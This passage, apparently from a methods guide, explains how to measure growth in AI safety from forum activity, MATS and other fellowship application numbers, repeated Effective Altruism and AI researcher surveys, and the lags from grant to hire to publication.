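The best solution is to ignore the tags and classify the text of every post with the same method, as with conference papers. Brooks did this using keywords and groups of similar posts. However, a small group with an unusual interest can dominate the keywords. In July 2025, "nematode" was more popular on the EA Forum than "existential risk", apparently because people concerned with animal suffering had become more vocal.

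### Rules on AI-written posts

Chatbots have made it easy to write a forum post, and the amount of new material submitted to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025. Much of it broke the site's rules and never appeared among its normal posts. In *Raemon's Shortform*, the moderator Raemon mentions about 30 new users to review each morning and guesses that moderators reject more than half of them, probably over three-quarters, for AI-written text.

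LessWrong has changed its rules on AI-written text more than once. In 2025 it banned such text from first-time writers but let established users publish it if they had edited it substantially and vouched for it. Moderators enforced this unevenly. In 2026 LessWrong began requiring all AI-written text to appear in labeled blocks. It also extended automatic rejection to established users and lowered the AI-detector score that triggers rejection. A fall in posts after the 2026 changes could therefore come from stricter filtering rather than less interest in AI safety.

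The EA Forum's policy is milder than LessWrong's. Since July 3, 2026, the forum has automatically labeled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, but it leaves most of them up and doesn't label older posts (EA Forum, 2026). The same submissions could therefore produce a falling series on LessWrong and a rising one on the EA Forum.

LessWrong publishes its rejected posts, so an analyst can add them to the accepted ones to see how many people tried to post. To build a series of human-written posts, the analyst can run one AI detector with the same cutoff on both forums over the whole period. Posts from before ChatGPT can be used to check the detector, because nearly all those it flags will be false alarms.

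## Reading application and intake numbers of training programs

Application numbers are a more direct measure of how many people want to enter the field than forum activity is, because applicants are offering to spend months on AI safety, while forum users may only want to discuss it. Intake, the number of people a program admits, depends more on the program's money, mentors and space. An analyst who uses intake to measure interest may date a rise in interest to the year a program got the money to expand.

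### Interest and capacity at MATS

MATS publishes the most detailed figures. The application counts from summer 2024 on come from its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which covers cohorts 6.0 to 10.0.

| Cohort | Applications | Intake | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | about 20 |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | – | – |
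| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2025–26 (9.0) | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | 120 | 100 |

From summer 2023 to summer 2026, applications grew almost fivefold while intake only doubled. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2023) reports that MATS had too little money to admit more people that summer and that its mentors had little time to spare. One mentor took nobody because no applicant met the required standard, so a shortage of suitable people can limit part of the intake even when a program rejects most applicants.

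Funding was still short the following winter. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let the program admit about 18 more people. Without the cut, intake would have fallen from 60 to about 45, although the number of applicants had hardly changed.

The main constraint may have changed since then. MATS had four fellows per mentor in summer 2023 but 1.2 in summer 2026. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors for that cohort, about twice as many as took part. A lack of mentor applicants therefore doesn't explain why MATS admitted only 98 fellows, though MATS may not have considered all the applicants suitable.

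Waiting lists measure unmet demand more directly. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, research groups ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. With more capacity, it could have made 50% more offers from the same ranked list.

Application numbers also reflect factors other than interest. More places and better-known mentors attract more applicants, and a program that rejects most applicants creates a growing pool of people who may apply again.

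### Six growth rates from one program

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in 2025 that applications were growing 1.8 times a year. In January 2026, in the podcast interview Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he gave a range of 1.4 to 1.7 times, "depending upon how you slice it". The published counts allow an even wider range. From summer 2024 to summer 2026, for example, the annual growth factor is:

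(2,210 ÷ 1,184)^(1/2) ≈ 1.37

| Cohorts compared | Applications | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 and summer 2025 | 461 and 1,454 | 1.78 times |
| Summer 2024 and summer 2025 | 1,184 and 1,454 | 1.23 times |
| Summer 2024 and summer 2026 | 1,184 and 2,210 | 1.37 times |
| Summer 2025 and summer 2026 | 1,454 and 2,210 | 1.52 times |
| Winter 2024–25 and winter 2025–26 | 878 and 1,296 | 1.48 times |
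| Winter 2024–25 and summer 2026 | 878 and 2,210 | 1.85 times |

Kidd's figure of 1.8 is close to the rate from summer 2023 to summer 2025. Most of that growth came in the first year, when applications grew by a factor of 2.6, so a comparison that starts in summer 2024 gives a much lower rate. The rate in the last row is high partly because it compares a winter cohort with a summer one.

Application counts also depend on which applicants they include. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first program with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who filled in the first form. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. The summer 2025 count of 1,454 seems to cover only people who completed every stage, since the 98 fellows are 6.7% of it. About 2,280 people (98 ÷ 0.043) must have filled in the first form.

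The 2026 figure seems to cover everyone who completed the first form. After removing seven duplicates, MATS counted 2,203 applicants, of whom only 804 reached the stage of applying to particular research groups. The work needed to complete an application also changed. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied for winter 2025–26, reports spending 4 hours on the general form and 13 on questions for particular groups. For summer 2026, MATS told applicants that the general form would take one to two hours.

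If we count first forms in both years, applications fell from about 2,280 in summer 2025 to 2,203 in summer 2026. The 2025 figure is an estimate, and the first form may have been easier that year, but much of the apparent 52% growth could still come from a change in what was counted. Whether the acceptance rate rose or fell also depends on which 2025 rate is used, because the 5.7% for summer 2026 lies between the two.

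Kidd contrasts the growth in applications with growth of only 25% a year in the number of working researchers, a figure based on McAleese's analysis. He suggests that employers' high standards and a shortage of founders may explain the gap. However, McAleese's yearly series understates recent growth. The fairest comparison of McAleese's two lists gave 33% a year for technical staff from 2022 to 2025, which is close to the 37% for applications since summer 2024, though the periods differ. The waiting list is therefore better evidence of a shortage of places than the difference between the two growth rates.

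### Seasons and deadlines

In all three years, MATS received fewer applications for the winter cohort than for the summer cohort before it. The successive drops were 7%, 26% and 11%. Someone who compared only summer 2024 with the next winter would have concluded that interest was collapsing. A student preference for summer does not appear to explain the pattern, since students made up 48% of the winter 2023–24 cohort and only 30% of the previous summer's. Even without knowing the cause, an analyst can avoid most of the problem by comparing cohorts from the same season.

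A cohort's name doesn't show when people applied. Applications for summer 2023 were open from April 8 to May 7, 2023, and those for summer 2026 from December 16, 2025 to January 18, 2026. The deadlines are therefore 2.7 years apart instead of three, which raises the growth rate between these cohorts from 1.69 to 1.79 times a year.

The difference matters more when linking applications to events. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, shortly before applications for that summer opened. Under the 2026 calendar, applications would have closed about two months before the release. Analysts should therefore date each count by its application period.

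In 2026, MATS also began running three cohorts a year instead of two. Applications closed on June 7 for the first autumn cohort and on September 6 for winter 2027. The number of applications per cohort may now fall because people have more deadlines to choose from, while the yearly total may rise because rejected applicants can try again sooner. Counting the different people who apply within 12 months would avoid both problems, but MATS hasn't published that number.

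### People who apply more than once

MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 whether they had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants (26%) had. After small corrections to the data, that leaves 1,633 first-time applicants.

Removing repeat applicants only from the latest count understates growth. Comparing the 1,633 first-time applicants with all 1,184 applicants for summer 2024 gives growth by a factor of 1.17 a year, but some of the 2024 applicants had also applied before. If repeat applicants already made up 26% of the total in 2024, the number of first-time applicants grew by a factor of 1.37 a year, the same as the total. The true rate is probably between the two, because fewer people had been rejected by 2024 and could reapply.

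A measure of current interest should include repeat applicants, since they still want to enter the field, but a measure of new interest should exclude them. Repeat applicants are also more successful, making up about a quarter of the pool but 86 of the 188 people whom research groups ranked and for whom MATS recorded whether they had applied before. Many of the people who come closest to getting a place have therefore been interested since at least one earlier round, so a rise in interest may take more than one cohort to affect intake.

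MATS's table only partly supports its claim that repeat applicants gain most of their advantage over first-time applicants in the early stages of selection. Among people who reached the last stage of the main technical track, research groups ranked 25.9% of repeat applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants, which is still a large difference.

Adding up applications to several programs counts many people more than once. yeedrag, for example, applied to seven programs and received offers from three.

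Applicants can reuse much of their work from one application in the next. yeedrag recommends polishing the MATS form because most programs ask similar questions, and Astra, another fellowship, accepts MATS's references and coding test scores.

There is no public data on how many AI safety applicants apply to more than one program, but a case from another field suggests how much multiple applications can raise the total. AIM-AHEAD, which runs training programs in health data and AI, received 1,346 applications to four programs from 775 people, or 1.7 each. If AI safety applicants went from 1.2 applications each to 1.7, total applications would rise 42% with no increase in the number of applicants.

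The same problem occurs within MATS. The 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 made 3,465 choices of research track, and some people apply to more than 20 research groups, so an analyst should count applicants rather than their choices.

### Wider advertising, easier forms and new tracks

A program that advertises more will get more applications even if interest stays the same. MATS used to rely mainly on word of mouth, job boards, Slack groups and forums, according to a post on the EA Forum. For summer 2023, MATS added a Twitter post and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, but neither brought a large influx at first. By January 2026 it had sponsored podcasts and the NeurIPS conference, and Kidd said that its marketing had only just started.

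MATS could measure this effect. When it advertised the summer 2026 program on an academic mailing list, the link included a tag that identified the list. With applicant counts by source, an analyst could track only the applicants who came through channels that MATS had always used.

Applicants' education levels might also show whether advertising reached new groups, but the published figures are unreliable. MATS concludes that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree has grown, yet in its own table that share falls from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% in summer 2026. The share with doctorates also falls, from 28% to 8% between the last two cohorts. The shares for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, compared with 98% to 101% in earlier cohorts, so a change in the form or missing answers could explain the whole drop.

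Easier application forms, like advertising, increase the number of applicants. In winter 2023–24, many mentors asked challenging questions in the application, and Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that the process discouraged some promising candidates. Moving the hard questions to a later stage means that more people are counted as applicants.

MATS's *Autumn 2026* introduces tracks for biosecurity and for founding organizations, which widens who counts as an applicant. To continue the old series, an analyst should count only applicants who chose at least one of the earlier tracks. Subtracting all biosecurity applicants would remove too many, because some of them also chose an AI track.

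Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17, 2026. The stipend is $19,200, up from $15,000 the year before, which may affect the number of applications.

### Other programs

No other large program seems to publish yearly application numbers. ARENA, which teaches technical skills for AI safety research, has no such public series, and only scattered figures are available for the others.

SPAR, a part-time online program, offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that fall and more than 130 in spring 2026. These figures measure capacity, and the spring 2026 count is the first to include biosecurity projects. A SPAR organizer mentioned 1,500 applications without naming the round. yeedrag gives an acceptance rate of about 18% for fall 2025, which would mean about 270 people accepted if the 1,500 applications were for that round. This fits SPAR's announcement on the EA Forum that it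 expected to accept over 200 people.

Kidd cited growth of about 370% a year in applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. Taken literally, this means applications nearly quintuple every year. He credited BlueDot's marketing and said that such growth couldn't continue. Without the underlying counts, an analyst can't tell how many more people applied.

Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Kidd recalled an acceptance rate of about 2%. Dividing 200 by 2% would give 10,000 applications, but the rate may describe only one cohort. Anthropic also accepts applications continuously, so a yearly count would have to use application dates instead of cohort start dates.

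AI Safety Camp, an online program where volunteers work in teams, has the longest record of intake. Its first eight editions had 251 participants in total. For the ninth edition alone, *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives 159, while *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* gives 130 because it excludes project leaders. Switching from the lower count to the higher one within a series would create false growth of 22%.

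The ninth edition was the largest up to that point, but it had only two staff members, and while it was running the organizers warned that the program would probably end without new donations. Intake can therefore grow while money is running out, if a program runs online and volunteers lead the projects.

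## Tracking priorities through repeated surveys

If ideas drove the growth of AI safety, people must have become more worried about AI before they applied for jobs or made grants. Surveys come closest to measuring this directly. Most surveys that run for several years use the same questions each time but not the same respondents, so the average can change even if nobody changes their answers. In a panel survey, the same people respond each time, so a change in the average means that some of them changed their answers.

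### How an average can rise when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 members of a community rate the importance of AI risk from 1 to 5. Forty give it a 5 and sixty give it a 2. Before the next survey, half of those who gave it a 2 leave the community. Nobody joins or changes their mind.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who give AI risk a 5 | 40 | 40 |
| People who give it a 2 | 60 | 30 |
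| Share who give it a 5 | 40% | 57% |
| Average rating | 3.2 | 3.7 |

If people who care less about AI leave, the average can rise by half a point even though the number who care most about AI stays at 40. Such departures do happen. In 2019, differing views on causes were the second most common reason effective altruists gave for their declining interest. Conversely, if many newcomers care mainly about global poverty, the average can stay flat while existing members turn to AI.

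For a community made up of two groups, A and B, the two effects add up:

change in average = change in A's share × (A's average − B's average) + change within the groups

The equation is exact if the gap between the groups is averaged over the two surveys and each group's change is weighted by its average share. The first term measures composition, and the second measures conversion as long as the people within each group stay the same.

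### The Effective Altruism Survey

The longest series on AI risk as a priority comes from the Effective Altruism Survey, which the volunteer group .impact started and Rethink Priorities now runs. Since 2015, respondents have rated each cause on a five-point scale: no resources (1), some resources but not a priority (2), significant resources but less than the top priorities (3), near-top priority (4) and top priority (5). Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that some options were worded slightly differently in 2015 and 2017 but had the same meaning.

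The May 2014 survey doesn't belong in the series because it asked only whether people supported each cause, so joining its result to later figures would create a measurement break. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, reports that 332 of 813 (41%) supported work on AI risk.

| Survey | People | Result for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 2,352 | Top priority for at most 9.4% |
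| 2017 | about 1,470 | Top priority for 16%, top or near-top for about 45% |
| 2018 | 2,455 | Top or near-top for 31% to 48% |
| 2019 | about 1,900 | Top or near-top for 44% to 49% |
| November–December 2022 | about 3,000 | About level with global poverty |
| 2024 | about 1,850 | Top priority for 35%, top or near-top for about 70% |

Some of these values are inferred. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* by .impact gives 37% for poverty as the top priority and 9.4% for the runner-up, research on which causes to prioritize, so the figure for AI risk was at most 9.4%. For 2017, McCormick reports in *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (2017) that 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI top or near-top, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. Only 3.7% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, so the overall figure was about 45%. The ranges for 2018 and 2019 are the survey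 reports' figures for groups of causes that included AI.

On this measure, AI risk gained little between 2017 and 2019 and a great deal between 2019 and 2024. The 2022 survey helps to date the later rise, because AI risk and global poverty had similar ratings that year. Global poverty was a top or near-top priority for 62% of people in 2019 and about 70% in 2024. If its share in 2022 was between those values, AI risk's share was too. More than half of AI risk's rise since 2019 would then have come by the end of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused much of it. This timing fits the EA Forum data, where AI safety's share of posts began to rise around autumn 2021.

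By 2024, AI risk and global health shared first place. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) reports that about 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority, and that slightly more rated AI the top priority (35%) than global health (30%). The 2024 survey seems to be the latest; a reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been none in 2025.

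The share of people who call AI the top priority is a poor measure of change, although it is the simplest figure to report. The 2018 form told people to choose one top priority, but 16% chose several. In 2024 the shares for five causes added up to 106%, so many people must have named more than one. A cause's share can rise because respondents give more top ratings overall, even if they don't value that cause more relative to others.

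The list of causes has changed as well. Until 2017 it had one entry for risks to the far future other than AI. In 2018 the survey replaced this with separate entries for biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, and added mental health. New entries matter less when people rate each cause separately than when they must pick one. In 2019 a separate question required them to pick one broad area, and 41% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks. That figure can't be used for AI alone because it covers several other dangers.

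Recruitment affects the results too. Hurford and colleagues warned that their 2014 survey probably had too many people from LessWrong, where the team had advertised it. About 31% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism there, compared with 20% in 2015. LessWrong members tend to rate AI risk higher, so this shift would have lowered the rating for AI risk and partly hidden any real increase.

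Surveys only a year apart can also mislead. AI risk received more top ratings than climate change in 2018 but fewer in 2019. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* lists three possible reasons: sampling, members changing their minds, and new members with different views. It cannot determine which is right without data on the same people over time.

### Evidence that people changed their minds

The best direct evidence of conversion covers 2015 to 2017. In an EA Forum analysis, Peter Hurford and Tee Barnett used coded email addresses to match 184 people who had taken both surveys. Of these, 36 (20%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 (4%) lowered it from that level. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 100,000 tries. The evidence is weaker for AI as the single top priority, because 24 people moved toward it and 13 away, which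 could happen by chance about one time in ten.

So the shift among these 184 people was real, but they were only 8% of the 2015 respondents, and all of them had stayed interested enough to answer again. The comparison leaves out anyone whom the growing focus on AI had driven away. The 2017 survey also offered past respondents a shorter form that covered only donations, as its organizers explained on the EA Forum, and people who chose it may be missing from the comparison too.

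In 2019 the survey asked everyone whether they now prioritized a different cause than when they first got involved. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% said they did. Of those who had switched, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. Just over half of the switchers chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area. Switching was therefore common, but the 42% covers switches between any causes, including moves from AI to animal welfare as well as the reverse.

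People who are more engaged consistently rate AI risk higher. In 2022, highly engaged respondents rated it the top cause on average, while less engaged ones preferred global poverty. Highly engaged people were also more likely to have switched causes. They may have changed their views after reading and talking more about AI, or people already worried about AI may have found more reasons to stay involved.

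This matters for the trend because the highly engaged made up 44% of respondents in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. But greater engagement alone can't explain the higher priority given to AI risk. If the share rating AI top or near-top were 30 percentage points higher among highly engaged people, a rise of 21 points, the smallest that fits the figures for 2019 and 2024, would require the highly engaged share to grow by 70 points, which is impossible from 44%. Moss also found that support for AI rose among both more and less engaged respondents between 2019 and 2022.

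Other changes in membership could still account for part of the rise. In 2019, people who had come to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours were 1.9 times as likely to prioritize AI as those who had not. If that organization brought in a growing share of members, the average would rise even if no existing member changed their mind. Unlike the departures in the example above, such recruitment adds to the number of people who care about AI. Measuring growth therefore requires the size of the community as well as its average opinion. The number of respondents is not a reliable measure of that size, because it depends on how widely the organizers advertise the survey.

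### LessWrong readers and machine learning researchers

The LessWrong community surveys instead asked repeatedly which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, with options including nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and unfriendly AI. About one in six respondents chose AI in 2011, and about one in seven did in 2012 and 2013. In all three years, more chose an engineered pandemic.

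These answers don't show that worry about AI was growing on the site in those years, but the question is badly suited to detecting it. People could choose only one disaster, so growing worry about pandemics would lower AI's share even if worry about AI also grew. The question was also about which disaster is most likely, and someone could think a pandemic more likely but AI more in need of work. The surveys didn't follow individuals. One reader suggested matching people across surveys by their answers to questions about stable facts, though this would occasionally join two different people.

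AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers who mostly have no connection to effective altruism or LessWrong. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all the questions from the 2016 survey in the same words. Both surveys went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, but they reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people). Much of their data therefore can't fill the gap between 2016 and 2022.

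Identical wording matters in these surveys because small differences can change the answers. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts asks about several topics in more than one way to see how much the phrasing matters. Early surveys showed that it did, so the group has kept all the versions. An analyst should compare answers across surveys only when they come from the same version of a question.

Between 2016 and 2022, surveyed researchers became more supportive of AI safety research, but their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe did not change. The share who said society should prioritize safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time rose from 49% to 69%. The median probability they gave to advanced AI having an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years.

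The 2022 survey took place that summer, before ChatGPT was released. In the next survey, in autumn 2023, about 70% wanted safety to get more priority. If ChatGPT had made many researchers more favorable to safety work, this figure should have risen further. However, the 2023 survey also covered authors from several other conferences and journals, whose views may have differed. The question's reference point had also moved, because society was paying more attention to AI safety by 2023. A person who still answered "more" was therefore asking for a higher level than in 2022.

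Many people who published at these conferences in 2022 had not yet entered the field in 2016, so the 20-point rise may reflect newcomers' views more than changes of mind. AI Impacts has also varied its payments to respondents to get more replies, which could change who answers. Some critics suspect that researchers unconcerned about AI ignore the survey. If they do so to the same extent each time, the measured level of concern will be too high, but the trend can still be right.

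### What happened between two surveys

Repeated surveys show only that a change took place sometime between one survey and the next. The matched members turned toward AI between November 2015 and spring 2017. In that period OpenAI was founded, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out. Any of these events could have persuaded the members, or they could have changed their minds gradually through discussion, and their survey answers would be the same in each case.

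The 2022 and 2024 surveys have the same problem, because the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the open letter of March 2023 and the founding of the British and American AI safety institutes all happened between them. Interpolating linearly between the two surveys gives an estimate for 2023, not a measurement, as it does with staff estimates made years apart.

Elsey and Moss noted that the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine might explain why ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security rose sharply between 2020 and 2022. But ratings of AI risk and several other causes rose too, so a broader shift toward existential risks was also possible. The date of the peak is also uncertain. Ballan describes most causes as peaking around 2020 and lists nuclear security among those that declined afterward, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp rise by 2022. An analyst dating the turning point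 should recalculate the averages from the original responses.

Filling a gap in a series with a different survey can create a false trend. In a supplementary survey taken between December 2023 and January 2024, about 600 effective altruists divided resources among causes, giving an average of 29.7% to global health and development and 23.2% to AI risk. The two causes were already about level in the 2022 ratings and tied in the 2024 survey, so placing the supplementary result before the 2024 one would wrongly suggest that AI risk caught up during 2024. Someone can rate two causes equally and still give more resources to the one that can use more.

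Response dates can sometimes narrow down when opinion changed. The 2022 survey was open in November and December, so FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out while people were answering. Comparing responses from before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30 could show whether opinion changed immediately. But people who answer late often differ from those who answer early, for instance because they needed a reminder, so the analyst should compare people with similar backgrounds who heard about the survey in the same way.

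### Correcting for changes in who responds

Reweighting keeps the mix of respondents constant. Suppose that highly engaged people gave AI risk an average of 4.0 in 2019 and 4.2 in 2022, while everyone else gave it 3.2 and then 3.4. With the actual shares of 44% and 55%, the overall averages are:

2019: 0.44 × 4.0 + 0.56 × 3.2 = 3.55

2022: 0.55 × 4.2 + 0.45 × 3.4 = 3.84

2022 with the 2019 shares: 0.44 × 4.2 + 0.56 × 3.4 = 3.75

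The unadjusted average rose by 0.29 and the reweighted average by 0.20, so 0.09 of the rise came from the larger share of engaged people.

Engagement is a risky trait to reweight by, however. If worry about AI leads people to become more engaged, reweighting removes part of the change the analyst wants to measure. A reader of the 2022 results also objected that the engagement scale favors people who work directly on a cause over those who donate. Traits that can't change later are safer, such as the year someone joined or where they first heard of effective altruism. Reweighting also can't make the sample representative, since nobody has a full list of effective altruists to compare it with. Without such a list, the surveys can't sample at random. They reach whoever sees the link and chooses to answer, so the usual margins of error, which cover only chance variation in random sampling, are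 too narrow.

Another option is to look only at long-standing members, which removes the effect of newcomers. In 2017, about half of those who had learned of effective altruism by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority, a larger share than among later arrivals. Hurford and Barnett took this as a sign that people turn to AI with time, but the early members may always have rated it higher. The same comparison for global poverty reversed within two years, with newcomers favoring it less than veterans did in 2015 and more in 2017. A better method is to follow one group, such as everyone who joined in 2014, through each later survey, though this still leaves out people who quit.

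### Asking people when they changed their mind

The 2019 question established whether people had switched causes but not when. Asking for the year as well would turn a single survey into a yearly series and fill the gaps between surveys.

The answers would need adjusting for the growth of the community. Suppose 30 people say they turned to AI in 2018 and 60 say they did in 2022. If 600 respondents were already members in 2018 and 1,500 in 2022, the conversion rate fell from 5% to 4%, even though the number of converts doubled. Each year's total should also exclude people who had already turned to AI, because they could not do so again.

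Memory causes further errors. People tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so some converts will say they always cared about AI. That would make the 42% in the 2019 survey too low. People also often remember events as more recent than they were, and they round to memorable dates. People who became worried gradually between 2020 and 2023 may settle on the release of ChatGPT, creating a spike at the date an analyst wants to test. Asking for the year before the reason helps, as does tying the year to the person's own life, for example by asking whether they had already started their current job.

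To measure these errors, an analyst could ask people who rated AI risk in 2015 or 2017 what they thought at the time, then compare their recollections with their original ratings. If a third of the people who once rated AI low now remember rating it high, the yearly series is missing many conversions. If the errors are small, recalled dates can help show which year opinion moved.

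## Estimating the lags between decision, grant, hire and publication

The same cause affects different data series at different times. Forum posts can appear within a day of news, but a conference paper comes only after several steps. A funder decides to spend money on AI safety and awards a grant. The recipient hires someone, who does the research and posts a preprint, and a conference presents the paper months later. To judge whether a gift in 2022 could have produced papers in 2024, an analyst needs to know how long each step takes and how much that time varies.

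### From a decision to an award

Funders take from a few weeks to most of a year to answer an application. At the LTFF the median was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a post by its departing chair. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and a few applicants waited far longer. In 2020 the fund had three rounds a year and received 211 applications. It then began accepting applications at any time, so people no longer had to wait for the next round. But it received 878 from March 2022 to March 2023, and its managers worked on them only part time. The collapse of FTX brought in more applicants and made each decision harder, so a dip in the fund's awards in early 2023 could partly reflect slower decisions.

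The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to run a grant round and pays after announcing the results. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on April 22, with recommendations due in September. It also makes "speculation grants", which guarantee the recipient a place in the round. Over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds received one, and most organizations got the money within a month of approval. A group may therefore start work months before its main grant appears in the fund's list.

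Grant databases don't show when a funder decided to spend more, but a public call for proposals sometimes does. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy announced plans to award about $40 million for technical AI safety research over the next five months. Applicants first sent 300 words, and Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* set a two-week target for inviting strong applicants to write a full proposal. The call covered both quick funding for the use of AI models, which an existing team can use at once, and seed money for new organizations, which have to hire before they can start.

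Government grants take longer to award. NIAID, one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), funds medical research. Its *Timelines & Due Dates* gives 8 to 20 months from application deadline to award for projects funded on the first try.

A funder that wants to give much more may also need more grantmakers. Open Philanthropy (2023) opened a hiring round for its catastrophic risk teams on September 29, 2023, because the teams were short of staff even though the organization had nearly doubled in size the year before. Applications closed two months later, on November 27, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter. The new staff still had to start work and evaluate grants before any extra money went out.

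### Hiring and training researchers

Open Philanthropy left 14 weeks between the application deadline and the start date for a summer internship in 2024. Adding two months for advertising the position gives a hiring lag of about five months. The lag will be longer for people who have to give notice at another job.

MATS describes its whole calendar for summer 2026:

| Step | Dates |
|---|---|
| Applications | December 16, 2025 to January 18, 2026 |
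| Tests, references and interviews | Late January to March |
| Offers | Mid-March to early April |
| Program | 12 weeks, June to August |
| Extension, which about 75% of fellows join | Another 6 to 12 months |

Someone who applied to MATS in January 2026 and joins the extension will finish 13 to 19 months later. Anyone who became interested in late January had already missed the deadline. If deadlines are evenly spaced, the average wait for the next one is three months with two a year and two months with three. MATS's move from two cohorts a year to three therefore shortened this wait by about a month.

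Doctoral fellowships take longer to add trained researchers. A doctorate usually takes three or four years in Britain and five or more in the United States, so most students who started in 2022 would finish between 2025 and 2028, though many publish earlier. Training people to lead research groups takes longer still. *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding* (Michelson, 2022) covers 6,744 American medical researchers with career development awards, which support scientists before they have large grants of their own. The median time to a first independent grant was 5.6 years, and 42% had not obtained one.

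Surveys of former fellows give a rough idea of what follows a short training program. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. About half had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

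These answers describe what people were doing at the time of the survey, so they can't show when someone moved into a job. The employment figures from a 2025 survey by MATS are even harder to use. Among 18 respondents from one group, 94% were at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. The categories must overlap, or some answers must refer to earlier jobs. Measuring the lag from training to employment requires the month when each person started work.

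A program can also bring forward work that would have happened anyway. In the 2024 survey, 14% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six months. If papers move from 2025 to 2024, the count rises in 2024 and falls in 2025, but the total doesn't change.

### From grant to paper

The large studies that follow grants through to papers come mostly from medicine. *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* (Riley, Bibb and colleagues, 2020) followed 27,016 large NIH grants from 2008 to 2014. The first paper appeared on average 15.2 months after the project started. Research on people took longer because it needs ethical approval and volunteers. Outside the behavioral and social sciences, grants that involved neither people nor animals averaged 12.4 months. These grants are the closest match for AI safety research,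 much of which needs only computers.

Later papers contribute more to the total, since each grant produced 17 papers on average. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that output from NIH and NSF grants typically peaked two to four years after the grant began. About half of the NSF grants from 2011 had produced at least half of their eventual papers within two years, compared with about a third of the NIH grants. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) found that a Swiss grant added about one article in each of the three years after the funding year, and that preprints also increased in the first of those years.

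Lags in clinical research are a poor guide to lags in AI safety, because much of the time goes into recruiting patients and waiting to see how they respond. *Italian program for independent research on drugs* reports a median of 74 months from contract to publication, and *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* reports a median of 6.3 years.

### Dating conference papers backward

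Authors must have done most of the work by the conference deadline. The table's dates come from ICLR's *2024 Meeting Dates*, ICML's *2024 Meeting Dates* and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers*, except for ICLR's decision date, which comes from its call, *The Twelfth International Conference on Learning Representations*.

| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Conference began | Deadline to conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
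| ICLR 2024 | September 28, 2023 | January 15, 2024 | May 7, 2024 | 7.3 months |
| ICML 2024 | February 1, 2024 | May 1, 2024 | July 21, 2024 | 5.6 months |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 22, 2024 | September 25, 2024 | December 9, 2024 | 6.6 months |

The papers in the 2024 count were therefore due between late September 2023 and late May 2024. If the research took nine months, it began between the end of 2022 and August 2023. The 2024 jump in the narrow count of safety papers at these conferences would then come from work that began in the nine months after ChatGPT's release.

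Papers for ICLR 2023 were due about two months before ChatGPT came out. ICML authors had only about two months after its release to respond to it, and NeurIPS authors had almost six. ChatGPT can therefore explain little of the doubling in safety papers from 2022 to 2023 unless most of the extra papers were at NeurIPS. Counting each conference's papers separately would test this.

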